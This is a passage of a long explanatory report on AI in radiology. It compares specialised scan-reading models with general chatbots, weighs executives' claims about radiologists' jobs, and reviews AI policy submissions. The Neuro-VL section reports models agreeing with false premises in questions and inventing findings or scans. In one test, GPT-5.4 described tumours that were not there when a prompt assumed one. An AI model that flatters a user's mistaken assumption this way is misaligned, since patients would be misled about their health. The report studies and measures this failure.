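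Both accounts report the gain in sensitivity without a matching figure for false alarms. That omission matters more for a model this broad than for a mammography product. If software checks a healthy person for 146 findings and correctly rules out each one 95% of the time, it will raise about seven false alarms on average (146 × 0.05 = 7.3). DAMO concedes something similar when it says that single-disease models are valuable for their precision and general ones for their coverage.

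RADAR is also less of a hybrid than its description as a "vision–language model" suggests. The files its developers released include BERT, a network that converts text into numbers and does not compose replies. In the AUC tests, RADAR gave a score for each finding, as mammogram-scoring software does, but it covered a much broader range of findings. However, *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology*, Zhejiang University's registration of the underlying observational study, lists report generation among the project's aims.

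### A brain-scan model that answers questions

Neuro-VL, a model from the University of Michigan, can converse. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 961,683 head and neck MRI and CT studies, each with a radiologist's report, from 440,236 patients. The team excluded from training all studies from July 2025 onwards and all earlier studies of the same patients.

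Like Gemma 3, Neuro-VL joins a vision network, which turns images into lists of numbers, to a language model. The vision network compares neighbouring slices first, then whole scans, then everything in the study. The language model is Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights.

Zhao and colleagues trained the vision network by contrast. They put a batch of $K$ studies beside their $K$ report summaries and had the network pick out which summary belongs to which study. If $v_i$ is the list of numbers for study $i$ and $t_j$ the list for summary $j$, the probability that the network assigns to the right match is:

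$$p_i=\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

The product $v_i\cdot t_j$ measures how similar the two lists are, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. For example, if the correct summary has a similarity of 0.8, the only other summary has 0.2, and $\tau$ is 0.1, the correct one gets a probability of 99.8%. Training raises that probability for both the full summary and a single sentence drawn from it, so that the network learns small findings as well as the overall picture.

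To teach the whole system to answer questions, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5 models turn radiologists' reports into 740,000 examples, and later added 230,000 that compare a patient's earlier and later scans. Early versions changed their answers when the multiple-choice options were reworded, described types of scan that nobody had supplied, much like the invented X-rays in *Mirage*, and answered questions without correcting their false assumptions. The team then made the model list the scans it had received, describe the findings, and only then answer. The team also wrote examples that paired a question about one patient's disease with another patient's scan, where the right answer was to correct the question.

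### How Neuro-VL compares with general-purpose models

The test set, NeuroBench, combines Michigan's held-out studies with 24 public datasets. The studies come from 21 countries. Models must answer 31,975 questions and write 3,933 reports. Averaged over 17 combinations of task and data source, Neuro-VL scored 15.9 percentage points above GPT-5.4, OpenAI's March 2026 model, and 16.9 above Gemma 4, an open model from Google. On scans of children, Neuro-VL got 89.2% right, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4.

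These margins are large, and reading complete studies is a harder and more realistic task than reading RadLE's single images. The margins may overstate Neuro-VL's advantage, because GPT-5 models wrote both the training questions and many of the test questions. Neuro-VL may have benefited from knowing their style, as the text-only model did on the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA. Familiarity with the style can't explain the whole margin, though, because five of the 17 combinations take their answers from diagnostic labels or lesion outlines instead of reports, and Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 on at least four of those.

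The comparison of written reports is weaker evidence. Neuro-VL's drafts won 2.4 times for every loss to GPT-5.4, but another language model picked the winners. That model's agreement with three clinical experts was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.64.

The abstract also claims more than the team tested. It says that Neuro-VL resisted misleading assumptions better than "leading frontier models from OpenAI and Google", but the Google model in the study was Gemma 4, and the methods section counts only GPT-5.4 as a frontier model. The study did not include Gemini or Claude, and OpenAI had newer models by the time the paper came out in November.

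The paper's tests with misleading prompts are the most useful for anyone thinking of asking a chatbot about a scan. Zhao and colleagues used 320 studies that radiologists had reported as normal and 246 brain MRIs showing a tumour or a stroke, and varied only the wording of the request. The table gives the share of acceptable answers.

| Scan and request | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral request | 96.1% | 87.7% |
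| Normal scan, request assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal scan, request assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Tumour or stroke, request names the right diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Tumour or stroke, request names the wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4 did almost perfectly when the prompt contained the right diagnosis and failed more than half the time when it contained the wrong one, so some of its apparent skill in the fourth row came from agreeing with the prompt. A patient who asks where the tumour is could get a description of one that isn't there. Neuro-VL's developers trained it specifically to correct false assumptions in such questions, and OpenAI could do the same.

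Zhao and colleagues note that all of these tests used stored scans, and that Neuro-VL's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A study of clinicians working with the model is under way.

### Tools that draft the whole report

Two companies are closer to selling such a system, and both have a Breakthrough Device Designation. Aidoc's covers the chest X-ray reports that First Read drafts. Harrison.ai's, from November 2026, covers software that also takes in the patient's earlier images, history and past reports. The FDA has cleared neither product. Harrison.ai reports in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that only 16% of devices with this designation have reached the market, though the company has obtained clearance for two of its own four such devices.

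Aidoc's evidence comes from a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, described in a company announcement that Imaging Technology News published as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Radiologists read some cases with First Read's drafts and others without them. Independent subspecialists, who did not know which reports had involved the software, then graded each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review system. They found a discrepancy likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

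Aidoc's headline figure of 45% fewer discrepancies on CT is a relative reduction. The absolute reduction is two percentage points, or one fewer important discrepancy for every 50 CT reports, which would still be a considerable benefit in a busy hospital. Blinding the graders was sensible, but the result depends on the two sets of cases being alike. If First Read handled more of the simple scans, or if the better radiologists used it more, the gap would appear even if the software didn't help. A grader's disagreement is also only a second opinion. The Swedish mammography trial could check its radiologists against cancers found later, but this study had no such check. Aidoc calls the results preliminary.

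Most of Harrison.ai's figures come from the company too. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, by Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, describes one of the company's research models, which they built by adapting a language model to radiology reports and then training it on about 6.5 million studies. The report also cites two outside evaluations of the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1.

| Evidence | Result | Who ran the study |
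|---|---|---|
| First Read, over 20,000 cases | Important discrepancies on CT 2.4% with it, 4.4% without | Aidoc (vendor) |
| Harrison.ai draft reports, pilot reader study | 49% less reporting time | Harrison.ai (vendor) |
| Harrison.ai draft reports, 14 urgent findings | Drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities a radiologist had missed | Harrison.ai (vendor) |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5, simulated UK radiology exam | Only system tested to reach the pass standard | Harrison.ai (vendor) |
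| Harrison.Rad 1, 117 cases | Reports acceptable in 65.4% of ratings, against 79.6% for radiologists | Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology |
| Harrison.Rad 1, comparison of drafted reports | Invented findings in 5.7%, against 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 | Academic radiologists, in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* |

The outside studies are less encouraging than the company's own, but they used an older model than the company's latest tests, and Harrison.ai has already released a newer one, Harrison.Rad 2. No row can be taken as a measurement of the product that the FDA will eventually examine. The 63% figure is also incomplete without the number of abnormalities the drafts reported that weren't there. A hospital needs both numbers to tell whether the extra catches are worth the time radiologists would spend removing mistakes.

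### Medical models that lose to general ones

Training on medical data isn't enough to put a model ahead of general-purpose ones. The Decoder reported that vision-language models trained for medicine did worse on RadLE 2.0 than the leading general-purpose models. On NeuroBench, the open medical models MedGemma, RadFM and LLaVA-Med trailed Neuro-VL by more than GPT-5.4 did. NeuroVFM, a brain-imaging model from the same Michigan laboratory, finished about seven points behind GPT-5.4, but it was at a disadvantage because it writes findings and can't answer questions, so GPT-5.4 had to answer from its notes. In the comparison of drafted reports that Mall and colleagues cite, two specialised systems, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX, invented findings in 19.3% and 53.8% of cases, far more often than Gemini 2.5.

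Size doesn't explain the difference. Neuro-VL's language model has 8 billion weights and LLaVA-Med has 7 billion, and Neuro-VL also beat Qwen3-VL, a general model with 235 billion. Training data is a likelier reason. Neuro-VL learned from nearly a million complete studies with their reports, in the one specialty on which Zhao and colleagues tested it. It would probably do badly on the broken feet and swollen appendixes in RadLE, which it wasn't designed to read. A company that advertises its model as "medical" tells a buyer very little unless it also says which scans the model was trained on, how many, and of what part of the body.

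### Whether general models will absorb the specialised ones

People who expect general models to win can point to imaging, where models with broader training have learned things that narrow ones could not and have outperformed them. *Pillar-0* (2025) reports that its model, which researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere trained on many kinds of scan, beat Sybil, a tool for predicting lung cancer, by 1.9 to 5.9 points on three sets of patients. The score measures how often the software correctly ranks which of two patients will develop cancer sooner. Merlin, the abdominal CT model, outperformed a series of comparable automated tools, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026).

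NIH calls Merlin a "general-purpose CT model", and the Chinese headline about RADAR also calls it general, but in both cases "general" means that the model covers many findings on one kind of scan. Neither result bears on whether Gemini will overtake Merlin. Gemini's rapid progress on RadLE is better evidence on that question. Neuro-VL also relies on general-purpose language models. It runs on Qwen3 and learned to answer questions from examples that GPT-5 wrote, so its successors will improve if general-purpose models do.

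The opposing view is that hospitals hold the decisive data. Zhao and colleagues argue that general-purpose models lack access to private clinical scans, which developers can't collect from the internet, and the size of Neuro-VL's lead supports them. Training Neuro-VL took roughly 2,600 hours of chip time, or about eleven days on the laboratory's machines. That is a tiny amount by the standards of the companies whose models it beat, so computing power does not explain its lead.

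Harrison.ai makes a similar case in *Domain beats generalist where it counts*. It discusses a *Nature Medicine* study in which general-purpose models beat specialised clinical products on licensing-style questions and doctors' queries, and points out that these text tasks don't measure how well a model reads scans. The company is right about this, though it has an obvious interest in the distinction.

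The underlying disagreement between the two sides is about whether the scans will stay private. Michigan shares its raw data only for non-commercial research, but hospitals elsewhere could license theirs, and Alibaba already develops both the Qwen language models and RADAR. Neuro-VL was also cheap to train, which counts against a lasting lead for specialised models, because a large developer with the same million studies could do the same work in an afternoon. On present evidence, specialised models with enough clinical data are ahead on complete brain studies, but that lead depends on access to the scans, which OpenAI or Google could eventually obtain.

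The two kinds of model may work together rather than one replacing the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models for particular organs could supply readings to a broader system that also handles laboratory results and medical records. A patient might then ask a chatbot about a brain scan and receive an answer based largely on a reading by Neuro-VL or a similar model. The chatbot's RadLE score would be nearly irrelevant to the accuracy of that answer. Neuro-VL's score would be nearly irrelevant too if the chatbot distorted the reading when rewriting it for the patient, and only a test of the two models together could detect that.

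### What a product has been tested to do

This suggests a simpler rule of judging a product only by what someone has validated it to do, whatever technology is inside it. US device law already works roughly this way, as the clearance of DeepHealth's Chest XRay illustrates. The rule also works for hybrids such as First Read, because one can ask how often its drafts are wrong without first deciding which family it belongs to.

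Architecture affects how much validation a product needs. Transpara takes no requests, so a radiologist's wording can't change its score. GPT-5.4's success on the same normal scans depended heavily on how the request was worded, so a single accuracy figure for it would be close to meaningless. Neuro-VL's results stayed consistent in those tests, but its early versions were less reliable, which the team discovered only because people with neuroradiology expertise questioned the model after each round of training.

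Whether a user can type anything into a system matters more than whether the system generates text. First Read writes sentences, but it only drafts reports from scans, so Aidoc can grade thousands of drafts against what radiologists wrote. If the same model had a chat window, that study would cover only a fraction of what people would do with it. Aidoc would also have to test how the model handles leading questions, wrong referral notes and missing images.

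## Executives who cite radiology as proof of what AI does

Technology executives seldom name a product when they talk about radiology. They bring up the profession when asked whether AI will take jobs, because a famous scientist once predicted that AI would replace radiologists and hospitals are now short of them. The example involves software that analyses images, but the question is often about chatbots, agents or AI in general.

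### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, said at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, reads Hinton's statement as an offhand remark or a hope and doubts that he meant it as a confident forecast.

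Hinton's remark was about image recognition. He made it six years before ChatGPT, extrapolating from the fast progress of neural networks on pictures in general. Evidence from clinics gave reason for doubt. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes computer-aided detection, an older and cruder kind of software for mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, Medicare began paying radiologists about $7 extra per mammogram for using it, and by 2010 it was used on roughly 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. That history was good reason in 2016 to doubt that accuracy in a laboratory would carry over to a hospital. Hinton could fairly have replied that deep learning was a different technology, and a year later researchers released CheXNet, a neural network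 that beat a panel of radiologists at spotting pneumonia on a test set of chest X-rays.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. The narrower claim has held up much better. By 2026, when his longer deadline ran out, RADAR had outperformed 8 of 11 senior radiologists on abdominal CT, although the best general-purpose models still trailed radiologists on RadLE. But his correction does not address his advice against training in radiology, which was a claim about jobs and the part that affected medical students. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that such statements still discourage applicants and could worsen the shortage.

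### Huang and "AI-driven radiology"

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use. On 19 November 2025, he was on stage with Elon Musk at the US-Saudi Investment Forum when Musk predicted that work would become optional in perhaps 10 to 20 years. Huang answered that in the near term AI would make people both more productive and busier, citing radiology as evidence. According to an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), he said that radiology had "largely been converted to AI-driven radiology" and that hospitals were hiring more radiologists "as a result of AI".

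Huang was talking about software that helps radiologists study images, and later in the same session he reminded the audience that AI is more than chatbots, so he did not confuse the two technologies. The problem is his use of "converted" and "as a result". Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI in their practice, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had begun to pilot or deploy it reported a high degree of success.

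Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Dallas, called Huang's account "sheer unadulterated fiction" on his blog. The Times of India's *As CEO of America's largest public hospital system says AI can replace* quotes his reasons. He thought software that reorders the reading list or flags bleeding and fractures had changed almost nothing. The only AI he thought had brought even small gains was generative AI that drafts the "impression", the conclusion of a report, from findings the radiologist has already dictated. If White is right, the AI that was helping radiologists most in 2025 was a language model that worked on text and never processed the scan, which is nearly the reverse of Huang's account.

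Huang also has a commercial interest in the story. Radiology Business' *Nvidia sees major shift in radiology to AI agents* reports that a wide range of vendors use Nvidia's technology in their imaging systems and software. That interest is a reason to check his figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### What the employment figures can show

Huang was right about the number of radiologists. The table combines US figures from Mousa and two articles by Quiroz-Gutierrez, one on Hinton and the other titled *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (2026).

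| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Practising radiologists, 2010 to 2022 | Up about 12% |
| Projected further growth by 2055 | 25.7% to 40.3%, depending on training places |
| Training places offered in 2025 | 1,208, a record, up 4% in a year |
| Radiology caseloads, 2018 to early 2025 | Up 25% |
| Open job postings, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days |
| Average pay, 2025 | $571,000 in one survey, $520,000 in another |

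The growth in headcount is very weak evidence about AI. Most of the 12% came before hospitals had much modern software to buy. A radiologist points out in *Sifting Through AI Predictions, Guesses, Hopes and Fears* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025) that training takes about five years after medical school, so nobody who joined the profession in 2025 did so because of recent software. The number of training places also limits the supply. As West notes, demand for radiologists could therefore fall without reducing the number employed, and the fall would show up in their pay.

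Pay and vacancies are better indicators, and both point to a shortage. Pay rose 9% in a year in the first survey and was more than 48% above its 2015 level in the second. The vacancy counts need more caution. Fortune (2026) reported 4,333 listings on the same job board in March, with posts taking an average of 130 days to fill. The 72% rise in listings over two months probably reflects what the board collects more than what hospitals need. In Nevada, which has nine radiologists per 100,000 residents, clinics use AI for administrative work while doctors make the final diagnosis, according to FOX News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026).

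These figures refute the prediction that radiologists would be out of work by now, but they don't establish that AI created any of the vacancies. The shortage has simpler explanations. Americans have grown older and more have health insurance, so doctors order more scans.

### The task and the purpose of a job

In 2026 Huang drew a general theory of jobs from the radiology example. He argues that a job has a purpose and that its tasks are only means to that purpose. A radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and help patients, and studying scans is one task. In his view, if software does that task faster, the hospital can take more patients and will need more radiologists. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that computer vision had been superhuman since about 2019 or 2020 (Healthcare Economist, *With AI, why do we still have radiologists?*, 2026).

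Huang gave his fullest version in May, in a conversation transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). Becky Quick, the interviewer, asked about Hinton's estimate of a 20 to 30 percent chance that AI ends human existence. Huang replied that many people are working to prevent such outcomes and that frightening the public does harm, and he gave the radiology prediction as his "tangible example". Here he does use an example about one kind of AI to support a claim about another. Hinton's mistake in 2016 was about how hospitals would use image software. It may be a reason to trust his forecasts less in general, but it is hardly evidence about the dangers of far more capable general systems.

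Some evidence supports the theory itself. Mousa describes hospitals' switch from film to digital images around the turn of the century. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Across the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Faster reading led doctors to order more scans. A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. This supports Huang's distinction, although radiologists who work remotely today probably spend much more of their time on interpretation.

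He lacks evidence that AI has saved reading time on the same scale. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check every alert. The Swedish mammography trial cut readings by 44%, but its baseline was two readers per examination, which few American hospitals have.

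"Superhuman" is also too strong. At the Milken event, Huang fairly limited the claim to "one narrow task", but then added that no human in the world could do better. Software for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer makes up about 60% of radiology models, according to Mousa, but those conditions account for a minority of the scans Americans have. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. In Knowable Magazine, Langlotz gives the example of software that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists who find 90%. The radiologists will still find some of the 5% that the software missed, because people and software make different mistakes, so they are useful as second readers even when the software has a better average score.

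Asked about regulation, Huang said that AI in imaging machines should face the same rules as medical instruments, treating it as a product with a defined job. By July, at an event for start-up founders, he was applying the lesson of radiology to software engineers, whose work is now passing to general-purpose models. Journalists can easily confuse his forecasts with other people's. Webull's *Jensen Huang Said AI Could 'Destroy and Eliminate' Jobs in Radiology*, a republished Benzinga story, presents the end of radiology as Huang's own warning, from a talk in June. Almost the same words appear in the May transcript, where he summarises Hinton's view in order to disagree with it. The investor Mark Cuban then replied that there was "no chance" of radiologists being replaced, a view Huang had already been expressing to audiences for months.

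### Amodei's answer to a question about relationships

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In February 2026 he appeared on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, and they discussed what would be left for India's IT service companies once AI agents could do much of their work. Amodei suggested that the companies' relationships with clients would matter more. Kamath doubted this, saying that he already used an AI for some of his own conversations and could imagine agents maintaining most relationships in future.

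Amodei answered by citing Hinton's prediction. In The Singju Post's transcript (2026), he says that AI "has gotten better than radiologists at doing scans" but that there aren't fewer radiologists, because they walk patients through the scan and talk to them. He says that "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away" but that some demand for the human skill remains. He adds that this may not hold everywhere, and that AI may eventually do better than most people at nearly everything, perhaps including the human touch.

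The AI in this story is Hinton's image software. Amodei did not say that Claude reads scans, and the published evidence would not have supported that claim. In the first RadLE test, five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 got 1% of the cases right. Anthropic had released newer models by February, but none had taken over reading scans from radiologists.

Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO's recent comments about the specialty* quotes White's main objection, which was to Amodei's "bold, straight-faced use of the past tense" for something that had not happened. In 2026, White wrote, the most technical part of a radiologist's job had not meaningfully changed. Maxim Saksonov, a radiologist in Thailand, said that AI had if anything added another layer to his work. White is right about the tense. Amodei described AI's takeover of image interpretation as done, rather than as a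 forecast people could argue about, when radiologists in the best trial of mammography software were still reading every examination. He was also wrong about the work supposedly left to radiologists, since they communicate mostly with other doctors and, in Mousa's account, only occasionally with patients.

Some of the criticism went further than the transcript supports. Radiology Business later wrote that Amodei had made "similar statements" to those of a hospital chief who wanted to replace radiologists, and The Times of India repeated the claim. In the transcript, Amodei argued that radiologists had kept their jobs. White also speculated about Amodei's motive, noting that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of about $380 billion. He couldn't decide whether Amodei was untruthful or ignorant, and the transcript doesn't settle which.

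Amodei used radiology as an analogy to argue that when machines take over one part of a job, the parts that remain become more valuable. An analogy can compare different technologies without confusing them, but this one fails. Mammography software leaves conversation to people because it cannot converse, whereas Kamath was asking whether software whose main ability is conversation would take over exactly the part that Amodei said would remain. Even if image software read every scan perfectly, that would not show whether clients would accept an agent in place of an account manager.

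People may well accept an AI doctor. In the comments under West's article, one reader says she prefers Claude to every doctor she has dealt with because it is patient and never short of time. She is only one enthusiastic user, but her experience is more relevant to Kamath's question than anything that has happened in radiology.

### Katz's plan for New York's mammograms

Mitchell Katz heads NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, with 11 hospitals. At a Crain's New York Business panel of hospital chiefs on 25 March 2026, he asked the others whether there was any reason not to press New York State to let AI read images "without a radiologist". According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", if hospitals were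 ready to take on the regulations.

Unlike Huang and Amodei, Katz proposed a fairly specific plan. AI would read mammograms first, and radiologists would check only those it flagged as abnormal. He expected "major savings" and wider access to breast screening. The plan would use task-specific software for the task where the evidence for it is strongest. In the Swedish trial, whose final results had come out two months earlier, low-scoring examinations contained very few cancers. Access is also a serious argument for the plan, since a hospital that can't afford enough radiologists may be choosing between software and a long wait. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, called the idea a "game-changer".

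The evidence still doesn't fully support the plan, because nobody in the Swedish trial relied on the software alone to clear a mammogram. The claim about "a great deal of radiologists" also extends well beyond mammography, since most radiologists read CT, MRI or ultrasound too.

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network, said on the panel that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software clears 9,000, then at that rate about 3 of the women it clears have cancer. It would have caught about 57 of the 60, which would be excellent. But software that cleared only 5,000 women could have the same error rate, and radiologists would then have to read the other half, which would shrink the savings. The rate also depends on how Westchester learned of the errors.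 In the Swedish trial, about 16 in every 10,000 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed in the two years after screening, even with radiologists reading. Lubarsky's lower figure may reflect a shorter follow-up, or a count of only those cancers that a radiologist could see on the same mammogram.

Radiologists replied angrily. Mohammed Suhail, of North Coast Imaging in San Diego, said that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. The evidence on low-risk mammograms doesn't support such a sweeping prediction. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, disputed the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he told a radiology conference in April that his system spends $9.2 billion a year, expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, and spends less than 1% of its budget on radiology labour. Replacing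 every radiologist would save at most $92 million, under 8% of the gap, before paying for the software. Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist at the software company Rad AI, also puts radiologists' salaries at under 1% of hospital operating costs. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, he adds that vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so a hospital that removed the radiologist would not know who was liable for a missed cancer.

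Other critics cited evidence about the wrong technology. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* contrasted Katz's remarks with Stanford researchers' finding that AI tools can invent diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed. The Medical Republic's *We're not making this up…* suggested that the same study gave the radiologists a point. But the study, *Mirage*, tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, not mammography software. Brunner also listed hallucinations among the reasons the technology isn't ready. Hallucinations would be a good reason not to have a chatbot read mammograms, but Katz had not proposed that.

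### Whether radiology predicts other jobs

Huang and Amodei both use radiology to reassure people in other professions. The example works only if software has automated the reading of scans, and radiologists say that it mostly has not. If White is right, radiology can't yet show the effects of automation that Huang describes. The steady rise in radiologists' pay fits White's account at least as well as Huang's.

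West also argues that, even if the software were excellent, the law would protect radiologists from replacement in ways that it doesn't protect most workers. He had GPT-5.1 pick ten radiology AI products at random, checked each himself, and found none that a patient could legally buy and use. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Only one of the ten products had its own billing code, and a hospital could bill it only together with human work. Some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. A company that replaced its programmers or call-centre staff with AI would face no comparable barriers.

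Ten products is a small sample, and patients buying software is not the most likely way for radiologists to lose work. A hospital that sent its scans to an AI company instead of a radiology practice would be a better test, but the billing and insurance rules apply to that hospital too, so the objection still holds. The rules probably exist partly because the software isn't yet good enough to work alone, and Mousa notes that the FDA has cleared at least one autonomous product, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. West thinks Mousa nevertheless underrates the legal barriers.

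Mousa herself generalises from other features of the job. Where work consists of many different tasks, mistakes have serious consequences, and cheaper service brings more customers, she expects software to lead at first to more human work. Where those conditions are missing, it may not. Machines already make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook, for example, and 98% on Instagram. These conditions are a more useful guide than "radiologists still have jobs" because workers can check each one against their own job. They might reassure an accountant but probably shouldn't reassure a translator of routine documents.

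Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that lists of tasks can settle the matter. In a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, Narayanan says that, as far as he can tell, no one has identified a task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists is growing. Radiologists do beat AI on RadLE's difficult cases, at least when the AI is a general-purpose model. Narayanan argues more broadly that outsiders underestimate what a job involves, and that most people who tried to split their own work into well-defined tasks would find something left over.

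Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, draws the same reassuring lesson as Huang. He compares radiologists with accountants, who moved into advisory work when spreadsheets took over their arithmetic. But he says most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI does not become artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do the whole job. Spreadsheets and mammography software each do one thing, while Amodei's company is trying to build systems that do nearly everything, which Herpfer's reassurance does not cover.

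## Cancer and climate promises in the case for building more AI

Medicine also comes up in arguments about what governments should do for the AI industry, such as speeding up permits for power lines or overriding state laws. The health benefit usually appears early, in a sentence about "AI" as a whole, but the requests that follow mostly benefit general-purpose models, which need far more computing power than software that reads scans.

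In February 2025 the Trump administration invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy on AI. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. Google and Anthropic both replied in March, and they used health quite differently.

### What Google and Anthropic asked for

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) opens by calling AI's potential "nearly unlimited" and saying that people can already see it "revolutionize healthcare", speed up science and improve the economy. The rest of the 12-page submission contains almost nothing about health, and it never mentions cancer or medical images.

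The footnote to the opening sentence cites a Google blog post about health and science, a news article about the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and a report by the consultancy McKinsey on the economic potential of generative AI. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's software for one scientific task, predicting the shapes of proteins, and it cannot hold a conversation. A reader can't tell from these sources which kind of AI is supposed to be changing healthcare.

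Google's requests are much more specific. The company describes a possible lack of new energy supply as the main near-term obstacle to building AI infrastructure, and cites a projection that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It asks for faster permits, more transmission lines, copyright rules that let developers train on public material, and a federal law to override state laws on "frontier" models (the most capable general ones). Google makes none of these requests on behalf of medical imaging.

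Google describes the benefits of AI as if it were one technology, but distinguishes between kinds of AI when it discusses regulation. It points out that autocorrect doesn't carry the same risks as a healthcare application in an emergency room, and it wants regulators to write rules for particular applications, building on each sector's existing rules. This is sensible, and for imaging software it means FDA review. But device law usually doesn't cover a general chatbot, so the same principle would leave a chatbot's reading of an X-ray unregulated.

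Anthropic (2025) is clearer about which technology it means. Its ten-page submission concerns "powerful AI", which it defines as a major advance on existing models. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use a computer as an office worker does, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. Anthropic expected it as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The submission mentions health only in examples of government work that AI could improve, which are care at the Department of Veterans Affairs and slow paperwork at the Department of Health and Human Services. Of these, at least the paperwork suits a language model.

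| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Health benefit | AI can "revolutionize healthcare" | Better care for veterans, faster paperwork |
| Technology meant | Unspecified | General-purpose models, present and future |
| Request on energy | Reform of permits and transmission | 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027, with faster permits |
| Request on rules | Federal override of state laws on frontier models | Government testing of powerful models for security risks |

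Anthropic justified the 50 gigawatts by projecting that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. It also asked the Census Bureau to separate large language models from other AI products in its annual survey of businesses. With that change, a figure for "companies using AI" would no longer lump together a hospital with stroke-detection software and a law firm with a chatbot.

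Like Google, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, mentions better health early in its letter. It is hard to say how much such sentences influenced the final plan. Anthropic welcomed the plan's commitment to faster permits for data centres and energy, and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. But the administration had already declared American dominance in AI its goal, so it probably did not need a line about healthcare to persuade it.

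### The AI Now Institute's objection

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, discusses both submissions in a passage on how "curing cancer" is used to justify the industry's growth. It quotes several executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he suspects that a scientist will someday ask an AI to cure cancer and get a cure a few weeks later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said AI might help to cure all diseases within a decade.

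AI Now accepts that AI helps cancer research. It credits image classification with advances in screening and diagnosis, and machine learning with finding new uses for existing drugs. But it argues that the most successful tools in research and patient care are not large language models or chatbots, which is what most people now mean by "AI". Since the successes came from other software, they do not show that medicine needs the unrestrained growth of the biggest AI companies.

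Transpara, the software in the Swedish mammography trial, uses convolutional networks that only look for cancer. Imaging models can also take very little computing to train. Training Neuro-VL, the University of Michigan's brain-scan model, took about 2,600 hours of chip time. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, that is 2.6 megawatt-hours, which a five-gigawatt cluster of the kind Anthropic described would use in about two seconds.

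However, that comparison leaves out the computing that went into the general-purpose models Neuro-VL relies on. AI Now's objection is therefore stronger for narrow tools such as Transpara than for the newer models that write and converse.

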